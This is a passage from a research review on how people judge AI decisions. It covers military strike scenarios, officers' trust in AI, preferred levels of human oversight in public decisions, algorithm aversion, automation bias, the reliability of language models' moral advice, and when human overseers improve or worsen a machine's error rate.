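People can object to a machine having the power to order a strike and still think it should choose the same action as a human. In *AI in the Sky*, Malle, Magar and Scheutz (2019) described a human pilot, an AI or an autonomous drone deciding whether to launch a missile at a terrorist compound. Launching it would risk a child's life, while cancelling the strike would risk a terrorist attack.

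Of the participants, 72% were willing to make moral judgments about the AI and 51% about the drone. More than 80% of these people said the machine should launch the strike, and they expected the same of the pilot. They blamed the pilot more for cancelling than for launching, but this difference was smaller for the machines.

The researchers think this is because people see the pilot as part of a chain of command, which helps justify launching an approved strike. They think people don't excuse a machine as readily on those grounds. If so, following an order might protect a machine from blame less than it protects a soldier. In the mine experiments, where no one was under orders, people blamed the human more for sacrificing somebody than for doing nothing.

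### What do officers want?

Military personnel would have to use these systems, and a majority of those in Carpenter's 2013 survey also opposed autonomous weapons. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) looked more closely at what makes officers trust military AI, using a conjoint experiment at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. The military will draw future generals and admirals from these officers.

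Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology in a large war against a powerful enemy. The descriptions varied nine features at random, including the system's precision, its autonomy and the number of civilians it killed. Officers rated their trust from 1 to 5, which Lushenko converted to a scale from 0 to 1. These are the average effects of some of the features:

| Feature | Compared with | Change in trust |
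|---|---|---|
| Most civilian deaths | 0–2 civilian deaths | −0.31 |
| Highest precision | lowest precision tested | +0.11 |
| Full autonomy | control shared with a human | −0.09 |
| International regulation | no regulation | +0.09 |
| Used to collect intelligence | used for strikes | +0.07 |
| High contribution to the mission | medium contribution | +0.05 |

Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect on officers' trust, partly because the scenarios ranged from almost none to a very large number. Human control mattered about as much as precision. Officers trusted systems with shared control most (0.68), and trusted fully autonomous systems (0.59) and manually operated ones less. Like the people who chose the advised doctor in the surgery vote, they seem to want a machine and a person working together. On average, officers did not distrust even fully autonomous systems, whose score of 0.59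 is equivalent to about 3.4 on the original scale.

Regulation also increased trust, whether it was American (0.66) or international (0.67). Regulation is a different kind of oversight from having a person approve each strike, because a treaty could permit a weapon that nobody supervises. Whether China or Russia had adopted the technology made no detectable difference to trust, which is surprising because people often cite competition with them as a reason to develop military AI.

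These results probably apply more to weapons and battlefield systems than to AI that advises a president, because the officers read about a technology that an army uses in a war, often with casualties. The paper, however, presents them as evidence about strategic decisions, such as whether to escalate a crisis. In an article for the Modern War Institute, Lushenko describes the same survey as about the battlefield. He adds that it produced nearly 100 high-quality responses and that the sample does not represent the US military.

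It isn't clear whether oversight matters more to officers than to the public, because the two groups never answered the same questions in these studies. Both prefer human control and care a great deal about civilian casualties. In the drone experiment, most members of the public were willing to give up the human pilot if the machine had a better record. Officers rated one system at a time, so their results can't show whether they would do the same. The clearest hint of a difference is that regulation raised officers' trust but, in earlier research that Lushenko cites, had no effect on public support.

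Lushenko later gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets training to become officers. They trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept inaccurate systems, particularly when these contributed most to the mission's success. Surveying each group once can't establish whether cadets will become more cautious as they gain experience or still hold these views when they are in command.

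## How much human oversight do people ask for?

In the surgery vote, most people wanted a doctor to decide with a computer's advice. Their votes don't show how much they wanted the advice to count or how carefully they wanted the doctor to check it. Even a doctor who signed whatever the computer recommended would fit the description. Researchers have since asked how much humans should be involved, mostly in decisions by governments.

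### A share of the decision

*How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence in public sector decisions?* (Haesevoets et al., 2024) reports three UK studies on how much weight AI should have in these decisions. Participants wanted it to have considerably less weight than politicians, citizens or human experts, and preferred it to advise these groups rather than decide by itself. They considered AI more suitable for decisions with little ideological content. Although sceptical, they did not want to exclude it altogether.

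*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) reports, apparently from the same research, that more than 60% would approve of giving AI 25% of the weight and politicians 75%. Some of those who approved may have preferred 10% or 40%, so this doesn't show that 25% is the ideal share.

It's also unclear what a quarter of a decision means. Suppose politicians score a road scheme at 40 out of 100 and the AI scores it at 80. The weighted score is 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 80 = 50, so the AI has raised it by ten points. But if the politicians and the AI vote yes or no, the AI's quarter of the vote can change the result only when the politicians disagree among themselves. People who approved of the 25% could have been picturing either arrangement.

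German studies also suggest that people want AI to support officials without replacing them. According to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), Starke and Lünich found in 2020 that people saw AI as more legitimate when it supported human decisions, and consistently saw decisions made by AI alone as illegitimate. In *With AI through the energy crisis*, Lünich, Roth and Starke found that people thought energy policy decisions made by humans alone were only slightly more legitimate than those made by humans with AI.

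A sizeable minority would go further for some routine matters. The Digital Democracy Centre's *Danes' support for AI in their interactions with the public sector* reports that a third of Danes would let an AI decide instantly whether they get a building permit, and that a fifth would use AI to give a diagnosis.

### How much of the work should the human do?

*Fair Governance With Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2023) described the human's role rather than giving it as a percentage. Its 1,598 American participants read about three public decisions: where to send police, which students a school should admit, and where to settle refugees. Each participant read about only one of four arrangements and rated the procedure's fairness from 1 to 7.

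| Arrangement | Policing | School admissions | Refugee placement | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 | 4.89 |
| Machine advises, human always does a separate analysis | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 | 5.20 |
| Human has the final say but usually relies on the machine alone | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 | 4.84 |
| Machine alone, with no human override | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 | 4.64 |

Participants rated the machine with a fully involved human as the fairest arrangement and the machine alone as the least fair. The gap between the highest and lowest averages was modest, at about a third of a standard deviation, and even the machine alone scored above the scale's midpoint of 4.

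Participants knew that the official in the third row examined only some cases, yet they rated the procedure about as fair as one with no machine at all. They still preferred an official who examined every case, so they did notice how much work the human was doing.

They also expected the combination in the second row to be the most accurate, which explained a considerable part of its lead over the human alone. Expected accuracy did not explain why they disliked the machine alone, which they thought was about as accurate as the human. In the bail experiment, expected accuracy explained more than a quarter of the human judge's advantage. Neither mediation analysis establishes causation.

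Hermstrüwer and Langenbach acknowledge that the machine saves no work under the favourite arrangement, because an official still analyses every case. Participants didn't have to weigh this drawback against fairness.

### What would people give up for a human?

People who would drop human review of visas to save £5 will agree that a human should be involved, just as people who think it essential will. A survey can therefore find almost unanimous support for something that few people value much. For example, 20 Norwegians who saw a prototype welfare service in *Exploring citizens’ stances on AI in public services* found it reassuring to have humans in the loop, but this doesn't show what they would have given up to keep them. In the nine-country survey by Jungherr and colleagues, people firmly agreed that machines need human control over life-and-death decisions, but then mostly accepted a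 weapon that appeared to have no human control.

Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, made people choose. In December 2019, they showed 2,143 people in the UK pairs of systems for processing work visas or parking permits. Some people read that officials had little discretion over parking permits, and others that they had a lot. The systems differed in accuracy, cost, the human's share of the decision and several other features. These are the effects on the probability that people chose a system, in percentage points:

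| Feature | Compared with | Visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 99% accurate | 80% accurate | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| £100 per application | £10 | −8 | −18 | −18 |
| No appeal | appeal possible | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| Human share of 25% | no human share | +1 | +1 | +4 |
| Human share of 50% | no human share | +3 | +1 | +1 |
| Human share of 75% | no human share | +4 | +3 | +1 |

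Accuracy and cost mattered much more than the human's share. Of the nine figures for human involvement, only the 4 points for a 75% share in visa decisions is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Someone who read only the University of Exeter's headline, *Human input boosts citizens’ acceptance of AI and perceptions of fairness*, might expect a larger effect.

The visa results also give a rough estimate of how much accuracy or money people would trade for human oversight. Raising accuracy from 80% to 90% added 8 points, and a 75% human share added about half as much, so it was worth about five percentage points of accuracy. By the same reasoning, it was worth about £45 per application. Both estimates assume that the effects rise evenly between the levels tested. As in the medical experiments, the ranking depends on the range tested, and human involvement would probably have looked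 more important than cost if the cost had varied only from £10 to £20.

The experiment may understate how much people want a human involved. Even when the algorithm made 100% of the decision, the description said that "an administrator processes the application", so people never saw a system without a person in it. In the medical conjoint experiment, where some visits had no clinician at all, a clinician's presence was worth 18 points.

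People may also have struggled to imagine an algorithm making 25% of a decision. Its accuracy mattered to them about as much when it made a quarter of the decision as when it made all of it, though it should have mattered much less. Horvath said in the university's announcement that people who get working technology are "willing to forgo heavy human supervision". The experiment doesn't quite show this, since people valued the human's share of the decision about the same whether or not the algorithm was accurate.

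The average also combines groups that responded differently. Among people who generally prefer dealing with officials to using an app, support for a visa system rose from 47% with no human share to 54% with a 75% share. The human's share made little difference to people who prefer apps.

Horvath and colleagues also suggest that people wanted to limit the human's role when officials had a lot of discretion over parking permits. This is possible, because discretion leaves room for favouritism, but their suggestion depends on the difference between +4 and +1 in the last column, which could easily be chance.

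In all three tasks, the right to appeal mattered far more than the human's share of the decision. If people assumed that a person would hear the appeal, they were still asking for human oversight, but only of disputed decisions. That would be much cheaper than having an official take part in every decision.

### Is a little control enough?

People who use an algorithm themselves seem to want some control over it, but not necessarily much. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to predict high school students' percentile ranks on a maths test and paid them for accuracy. Participants could use their own forecasts or a statistical model's, which they knew were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Some could adjust the model's forecasts slightly if they chose to use it.

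| Permitted adjustment | Chose the model, first study (288 people) | Chose the model, second study (816 people) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% |
| Up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Up to 5 percentiles | not tested | 71% |
| Up to 2 percentiles | not tested | 68% |

An adjustment of 2 percentiles can correct only about a ninth of the model's average error, but it attracted almost as many people as an adjustment of 10. Participants who could move a forecast by up to 2 percentiles moved it by only 1.33 on average.

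In a third study, 818 people made ten forecasts using the model and then learned how well they had done. Those who could adjust the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles were about as satisfied as those who could change them freely, and both groups were more satisfied than people who had to accept the model's figures. The people who could make changes also came to think better of the model. When choosing a method for the next ten forecasts, 30% of those who had been able to make changes chose the model with no changes, compared with 12% of those who hadn't.

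This suggests that people who want human oversight may be satisfied with nominal control. If a court let judges alter a risk score by a point or two, the judges might accept the program more readily, even though this would change almost nothing. The fairness ratings for the official who usually relies on the machine also suggest that nominal control may be enough. If so, a rule requiring a human in the loop could reassure people without giving the human much to do.

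It's a large step from forecasting to public decisions, though. Dietvorst's participants controlled the forecasts themselves, and nobody else's future depended on those forecasts. A prisoner can't adjust his own risk score, and knowing that a judge can may not reassure him much. In the Kramer surveys, telling people that humans could override the computer made no significant difference.

People subject to a decision may also care about who the human is. Yurrita and colleagues (2025) studied algorithmic policy enforcement in an experiment with 223 people, varying the human decision maker's profile, the type of model and the source of its data. Only the profile affected how capable participants thought the decision maker was.

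When people have time to explain what they want, they ask for more than a human to sign off on the machine's decision. In *Balancing Automation and Discretion* (Aljuneidi, Heuten and colleagues, 2026), 43 people used a self-service kiosk to renew an ID card and to apply for social housing. The kiosk seemed automatic, but a person secretly controlled at least part of it (a "Wizard of Oz" set-up). Participants experienced one of three arrangements: AI alone, AI under human supervision, or a human with AI advice.

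Neither the stakes nor the arrangement had a significant effect on their ratings. With only about 14 people in each group, the study had a good chance of detecting a difference between two groups only if it was roughly a full standard deviation or more. That is about five times the average aversion in the Zehnle meta-analysis, so the result doesn't show that the arrangement is unimportant.

In interviews, participants said they valued human involvement but wanted it to be meaningful, not symbolic. They wanted to explain their circumstances before the decision and to have a conversation afterwards that would help them appeal. The group was small, and nobody had to choose between a conversation and a faster decision. Still, their comments are consistent with the large effect of appeals in the permit experiment, and a 2-percentile adjustment doesn't provide the explanation or the conversation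 they wanted.

### Trusting the government but feeling less in control

People can welcome a machine's results and still feel that they have lost some control. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, showed about 1,200 people in the UK descriptions of tax administration, welfare claims and bail decisions. In some descriptions humans did the work, and in others AI did routine tasks and brought clear benefits.

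The beneficial AI raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71. But it also increased people's sense that they were losing control over important decisions, from 4.14 to 4.50 on a 7-point scale. Both effects appeared for tax, welfare and bail.

Other participants read about the same benefits along with one of three problems: the government could become dependent on AI, people might not be able to challenge its decisions, or nobody could properly examine how it worked. Trust fell below the level for human officials, and the sense of lost control rose to about 5.4. Between 65.6% and 70.5% of these participants wanted the state to use less AI.

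Wuttke and colleagues see a risk that governments will win support with early successes and lose it once people notice these problems. The experiment didn't follow anyone over time, and participants never read about the faults of human officials, who can also be hard to understand or challenge. Some of the drop may be how people would react to bad news about any system.

The study doesn't show whether oversight would restore the feeling of control, because none of the descriptions included a human check as a remedy. Comparing a right of appeal with an official who approves every decision would show which of them people miss more.

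### Does aversion create the demand for oversight?

People may want a human to supervise machines because they dislike or distrust machines, or because they want a check on anyone who has power over them. Some people may also be wary of new technology in general, which could lead them both to dislike machines and to ask for human supervision, even if the dislike doesn't cause the request.

Dietvorst and colleagues have the most direct evidence that aversion to machines doesn't fully explain why people want control. In an additional experiment, they offered some participants a model's forecasts and others another person's. Being able to adjust the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share who used the model's from 46% to 69%, and the share who used the other person's from 21% to 41%. The two increases were statistically indistinguishable, so people wanted about as much control over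 a fallible person's forecasts as over a fallible model's.

The policing ratings are also hard to explain solely by aversion to machines. Participants thought a police officer deciding alone was no fairer than a machine deciding alone, and they preferred the two together to either one alone. They may have wanted the machine to check the officer as much as they wanted the officer to check the machine. But for school admissions, they rated the human alone clearly above the machine alone, so aversion probably contributes to the demand for human oversight in some settings.

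A better test would describe visa decisions made by either an official or an equally accurate machine, and ask how much longer people would wait for a separate official to review each decision. Suppose they would wait eight extra days when the machine decides and six when the official does. Six of the eight days would then reflect a general wish for checks, and only two would be specific to machines.

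That comparison would separate the two demands, but it wouldn't prove that aversion causes the extra two days. To test that, researchers would have to change how people feel about the machine and see whether the demand for review changes. Giving people evidence that the machine is more accurate wouldn't work, because a more accurate machine needs less checking whether or not anyone dislikes it. Changing its name or appearance might work, as long as people don't take a friendlier name as a sign that it has less power.

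## Do these attitudes follow how reliable the machine is?

If people want human oversight because machines make mistakes, they should ask for less of it as machines improve. To test this, researchers need to measure how reliable a machine is, and there is no agreed way to do that for many moral decisions.

Some decisions depend on a fact that somebody can check later, such as whether an aircraft is hostile or a borrower repays a loan. For these decisions, reliability means how often the machine is right, with more weight on the mistakes that do more harm. Parole fits this only partly, because the authorities can see whether the prisoners they release commit new crimes but never find out whether those they kept in prison would have. Even a perfect forecast of reoffending wouldn't settle how much risk justifies keeping somebody in prison.

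Researchers can't check a machine's answer to that last question against later events, so they use other standards. They test whether the machine answers the same question the same way each time, whether it agrees with people who have thought carefully about the matter, or whether its reasons are good. None of these is enough alone. For example, a program that always favoured the richer party would pass the consistency test.

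### How reliable are language models on moral questions?

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which nearly 600 people each compared moral analyses by six language models and by ordinary people. On short dilemmas from earlier research, every model did at least as well as the people. In the second experiment, which used new scenarios that mixed important facts with irrelevant ones, three of the six models did worse than people at identifying which facts mattered. The published estimates imply that judges preferred Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the ordinary person on this point about 41% of the time.

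The judges were members of the public, though, and they rated professional philosophers no higher than anyone else. Either philosophers have no special skill at this or the public doesn't recognize it, so the ratings may partly measure popularity.

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) tested newer models with MoReBench, a set of dilemmas for which philosophers had listed the points a good answer should cover. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 70.9 out of 100 and GPT-5.4 scored 68.2. But when the models were asked to write such lists themselves, Claude's covered 89% of what the philosophers had included and GPT-5.4's covered 88%. Zhu and Lazar also judged that 44% of the philosophers' criteria were too narrow by the benchmark's own rules. Rewriting those criteria raised the average score of 13 models from 70.9 to 89.3.

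Models from 2026 therefore seem able to identify most of what a philosopher would consider relevant, but it is less clear whether they use it reliably. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, covered 86% of the philosophers' points, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, so the test may be easy or leniently marked. GPT-5.4 also proposed the rewrites that raised its own score, although another model reviewed them. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that their method can't show whether a recommendation follows from the points a model lists, or whether the model would identify what matters in a messier situation. They cite other work from 2026 in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases.

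Consistency is easier to define but still awkward to test. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) examines whether five models, including GPT-5.2, rank values transitively. If a model puts honesty above loyalty and loyalty above politeness, it should also put honesty above politeness. The method needs the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next word, so it excludes Claude, which doesn't provide them, and tests the other models only with their step-by-step reasoning switched off. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) raises the deeper difficulty that a model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives instead of one stable standpoint. A good answer to one question is then only weak evidence that the model will answer the next one well.

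A machine that gives good reasons isn't necessarily reliable either. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) tested 13 models and found that they overwhelmingly used the language of mature moral reasoning, regardless of size, but some chose actions that didn't match the reasons they gave.

### Does a better machine win more acceptance?

Because of these difficulties, most research on whether attitudes follow reliability uses tasks with a known answer. One test is whether people accept the machine more when it is more reliable. A stricter test is whether they show calibrated reliance, following the machine when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

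People can die when operators rely on a machine that is wrong or reject one that is right. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which errors by the Patriot missile's automated systems, and a practice of defaulting to the automated settings, contributed to three deaths. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 as an example of the opposite mistake. According to the paper, the American warship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected that identification.

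On the first test, the side-by-side surgery experiment showed that people can respond strongly to a better success rate when they read it as a number. Outside experiments, they often learn how good a machine is by watching it work, mistakes included. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) studied what happens then. In its first study, 361 people played a business school admissions officer whose task was to forecast how well real past applicants had done compared with their classmates. Some first made 15 practice forecasts, some watched a statistical model make them, some did both and some did neither. They all then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more applicants.

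The model was more accurate than the humans in all five studies. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in the admissions task, and 90–97% larger in a second task, ranking US states by their number of airline passengers. Yet participants who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it than those who hadn't. Of the 741 participants who saw both forecasters perform, 83% saw the model do better. Even these people chose the model less often than participants who had never seen it perform, and the difference was statistically significant in three of the four studies that tested it.

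Some loss of confidence in the model was justified, even though this looks like the reverse of following reliability. In the larger airline study, participants who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only 6. Those who had watched it expected about 15, which was closer but still too high.

Participants went wrong when they compared the model with themselves. After watching it, they put the model's average error at about 6 ranks and their own at 7 or 8, so on average they still thought it was the better forecaster. But even among people who expected the model to make more perfect forecasts than they would, 55% of those who had seen it perform bet on it, compared with 63% of those who hadn't. People seem to have held the model's errors against it more than they held their own worse performance against themselves.

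The size of the model's lead may have mattered. The published test statistics imply that the correlation between watching both forecasters and rejecting the model was about 0.38 in the first admissions study, and 0.12 and 0.15 in the two airline studies, where the model's lead was much bigger. The airline studies also recruited different people and paid them differently, so this is weak evidence.

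Participants thought that humans were better than the model at learning from mistakes, which, if true, would be a good reason to forgive human errors more readily. In one study, however, the same participants were off by an average of 29.1 percentiles during practice and 28.6 afterwards, while the model's average error stayed at 22.6. Perhaps 15 forecasts were too few to learn much from, but these results don't suggest that people would soon have caught up.

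### The same mistakes under a different name

In *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023) compared attitudes to a human and a machine with identical performance. They showed 179 Americans ten loan applicants, with a prediction of whether each would repay. Some participants read that a credit analyst had made the predictions, and others that a statistical model had. Four of the ten predictions were wrong, each for an applicant who was predicted not to repay but did. Participants rated the model's predictions as less fair than the analyst's (*d* = −0.33) and were less willing to have their own bank use the model (*d* = −0.53).

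Participants rated the model and the analyst about equally until the first mistake. Ratings of both then fell, but the model's fell further. In the bail experiment, by contrast, people doubted the algorithm's accuracy without seeing any of its work.

In half of the groups, all four mistakes were about women. One participant in these groups called the model "pretty sexist", while another called the analyst "very fair". Mok and colleagues conclude that biased mistakes widen the gap, because the model's ratings fell significantly further than the analyst's after a biased mistake but not after an unbiased one. They may well be right, but a significant result in one half and a non-significant one in the other doesn't show that the halves differ, and each of the four groups had only about 45 people.

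People may have good reason to react more strongly to a biased model than to a biased analyst. A bank may apply the same model to every applicant, so a bias against women would affect every woman who applies, while one prejudiced analyst sees only some of them. This could justify not wanting the bank to adopt the model, but it is a weaker reason for calling the model's predictions less fair, since the analyst's predictions were the same.

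### Can people tell good advice from bad?

The second test requires people to judge individual pieces of advice. Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tail. After most answers, participants received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could then change their answers. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its recommendation was right.

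Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. Right and wrong recommendations were equally common, so about half of the recommendations must have contradicted the participant's first answer. If nobody changed an answer that the adviser had confirmed, participants changed their answer about 46% of the time when the adviser contradicted them.

How often people switched after hearing from the AI varied with their knowledge and experience of AI. Allowing for other differences, the rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. On this view, people with a little experience of AI trust it too much, and further experience corrects them.

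The curve alone doesn't show this, because people can switch less by ignoring good advice as well as bad. A result in the appendix gives some evidence that experience goes with better calibrated reliance. Among participants who had done badly in the practice rounds, those with little background in AI were right only about half the time when the algorithm changed their minds, which is no better than switching at random if their first answers were guesses. Those with the most background were right nearly 70% of the time. However, few people were near the top of the scale, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly.

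### Are future officers better calibrated?

Kahn and colleagues repeated the aircraft task in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, who are trained in both military decisions and AI. They compared the cadets with the 702 members of the earlier public sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Switched when the adviser had extensive testing | 11.7% | 8.5% |
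| Switched when the adviser was still in testing | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| Switched after AI advice | 12.1% | 6.5% |
| Switched after a human analyst's advice | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong (easier rounds, adjusted) | 18.2% | 8.3% |

(The paper's summary tables give overall switching rates about twice as high as these, 23% for the public and 14% for the cadets, so the differences between the groups are safer to rely on than the exact levels.)

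The last row directly measures automation bias, because participants in the easier rounds could see enough of the aircraft to know that the AI was wrong. Cadets followed it less than half as often as the public, even after adjustment for their better practice scores. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust in AI is better calibrated.

But the cadets also switched only about half as often overall, and someone who ignores every recommendation will never follow a bad one. To show that they could tell good advice from bad, they would also have to accept correct advice when their first answer was wrong. The paper reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of cases, but this figure seems to include rounds in which the participant's first answer was already right, so it doesn't show how often they rejected correct advice that they needed.

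The cadets' attention to testing is also hard to interpret. It would be a good habit in the army, where a tested system should usually be more accurate than an untested one. But in this experiment the tested advisers were no more accurate than the others, so listening to them more did not help the cadets.

Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison can't show whether West Point's training caused the difference. The cadets were mostly men at one American institution, while the public sample came from nine countries and took part in 2022, three years before the cadets. Studying people who supervise machines as part of their job would give better evidence of how trained overseers behave.

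### Moral advice that contradicts itself

In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) studied unreliable moral advice without deciding which answer was correct. Two weeks after ChatGPT's release in 2022, they repeatedly asked it, in slightly different words, whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. They then showed each of 1,851 Americans one of these answers and a version of the trolley problem that involved either diverting the trolley or pushing somebody off a bridge.

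Participants found the sacrifice more acceptable if the advice favoured it, and in the bridge dilemma the advice changed the majority view. The advice had this influence whether they read that it came from ChatGPT or from an unnamed moral adviser. The effect was about the same for both sources in the first dilemma. In the bridge dilemma it may have been weaker for ChatGPT, though the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.054).

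When Krügel and colleagues asked participants whether they would have made the same judgement without ChatGPT's advice, 80% said yes. But what participants said they would have decided alone still depended on which advice they had read. Many of them had therefore probably adopted ChatGPT's position without realizing it.

The analysis included only the 767 people who could correctly say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. They may have read the advice more closely than most users would, so the effect on everyday users could be smaller.

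Participants also could not notice the inconsistency, because each saw only one answer. The experiment is therefore a poor test of whether people ignore evidence of unreliability, though it does show that an unreliable adviser can influence people who have no such evidence. The Landes experiment is more worrying, because the chatbot still influenced people who had already seen it produce nonsense.

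In *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, Ikeda (2024) followed up the trolley experiment with two studies of 1,925 people in total. ChatGPT's advice again affected decisions about as much as an expert's, though it had little influence on some decisions, particularly those based on negative emotions. People who were more afraid of being wrong were more easily influenced by both sources. Their trust in AI did not explain this, so a survey about trust in AI could miss the people most likely to follow it.

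### What do people go by instead?

People seldom know a machine's success rate, and they learn little about it from watching the machine briefly. Suppose a patient's family sees a decision maker handle ten cases and make one mistake. This would happen about 32% of the time with a decision maker that has a 95% success rate, and about 19% of the time with one that has a 75% success rate, so the mistake is more likely to have come from the better one. Seeing an error can justify lowering very high expectations, but it doesn't justify switching to somebody who makes more errors.

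When people don't know a decider's track record, it can be reasonable for them to consider whether it is a human or a machine. A family that knows nothing about HealthComp except that it is a computer has some reason to prefer an experienced doctor, because doctors have training and a licence. That reason becomes weaker once the family has comparable success rates for both, and it can't justify rating identical predictions differently.

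A description of how much testing a machine has had is more informative, provided the tester has no interest in selling it. In the nine-country experiment, such descriptions raised the rate of switching after AI advice by less than two percentage points on average. The effect was substantial among people with above-average trust in AI and smaller among the others. If this holds more widely, publishing test results may do least to persuade the most sceptical people.

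People also take their own ability into account, which makes sense when they can judge it. Participants who identified all five practice aircraft correctly changed their answers after AI advice about 18% of the time, while those who got none right did so more than 25% of the time. Both groups had learned from the practice rounds how good they were. People facing a moral dilemma rarely get such feedback, and in the Krügel experiment 79% of participants considered themselves more ethical than the others.

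Readers can most easily judge moral advice by how convincing it sounds, but polished writing is a poor guide because even weak models can write well about ethics. The reasons are more useful if the reader can check them. For instance, if a chatbot mentions a relative's interests that she had overlooked, she can take them into account without trusting its verdict. Krügel and colleagues suggest asking a chatbot for arguments on the other side. She could also ask the same question again in different words, which would give her a chance to notice the contradictions that participants in their study never saw.

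## Does a human overseer make the decisions better?

Someone who checks a machine's decisions will catch some of its mistakes, but she will also overrule it in some cases where it was right. For yes-or-no decisions, simple arithmetic shows which effect is larger. Suppose that the machine is wrong in a share *m* of cases, and that the overseer corrects a share *c* of its errors and wrongly overrides a share *f* of its correct decisions. The errors that remain are the ones she misses plus the ones she adds:

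$$\text{final error rate} = m(1-c) + (1-m)f$$

Say a machine makes 1,000 parole decisions and gets 5% of them wrong, which is 50 mistakes. An overseer who corrects 40% of these removes 20. If she also overrides 3% of the 950 correct decisions, she adds 28.5 on average, and the error rate rises from 5% to 5.85%. Her 3% looks careful, but it applies to 19 times as many cases as her 40%. She reduces errors only if

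$$f < \frac{cm}{1-m}$$

which here means below about 2.1%. There is an easier way to put this. Overriding a yes-or-no decision always reverses it, so oversight reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. In the example, 20 out of 48.5 are right, or 41%.

A human overseer will find it harder to improve the decisions of a more accurate machine, because there are fewer errors to correct and more correct decisions to overturn by mistake. The table shows how the same overseer would affect the decisions of three machines.

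| Machine's error rate | Error rate with the overseer | Oversight helps if *f* is below | She must be likelier to override a wrong decision than a right one by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14.4% | 10% | 4 |
| 5% | 5.85% | 2.1% | 19 |
| 1% | 3.57% | 0.4% | 99 |

In practice, *c* and *f* would probably change as the machine improved. Its last few errors might be the hardest to spot, or they might be so absurd that anyone would notice them. Being more sceptical of the machine raises both *c* and *f*, so it doesn't solve the problem. This is why the West Point cadets' low rate of following wrong advice was hard to interpret. An overseer who overrode at random would worsen the decisions of any machine that was right more than half the time.

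The formula counts all errors equally, but the overseer in the example would still be worth having if the errors she corrected did, on average, at least 1.4 times as much harm as the errors she added. The formula also compares her with the machine alone. If the law requires a person to decide, it may matter more whether she does better with the machine than without it.

### Better than the person, worse than the machine

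These two comparisons had different results in experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured how well people, an AI and the two together did the same task. Its effect sizes are in Hedges' *g*, which is almost the same as the *d* in the meta-analyses of aversion. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

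The second result depended heavily on whether the people or the AI performed better alone. When the people did, the combination beat both (0.46), but when the AI did, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (−0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so most of these people were in a position much like an overseer's.

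One of the experiments shows the difference clearly because it used AI with the same accuracy for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Adding human judgment to the AI's raised the error rate from 27% to 31% on the hotel reviews, but cut it to 10% on the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. This is plausible, but the experiments weren't designed to test it.

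The average of −0.23 may make combinations look slightly worse than they are. The researchers picked the better performer after seeing the results, and the higher of two imprecise scores tends to be too high. A hospital choosing a system in advance may not know whether its doctors or the machine will do better. Still, that overestimate is unlikely to explain a loss as large as −0.54.

Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative, so their results may not hold for newer systems. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and combine 1,955 results on generative AI from 420 papers. As in the earlier experiments, people did better with AI than without it (0.53), but in the 171 results that also included the AI alone, the combination did worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (−0.35). Crowdworkers gained less than other participants,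 so the average gain may understate how much AI helps professionals such as doctors.

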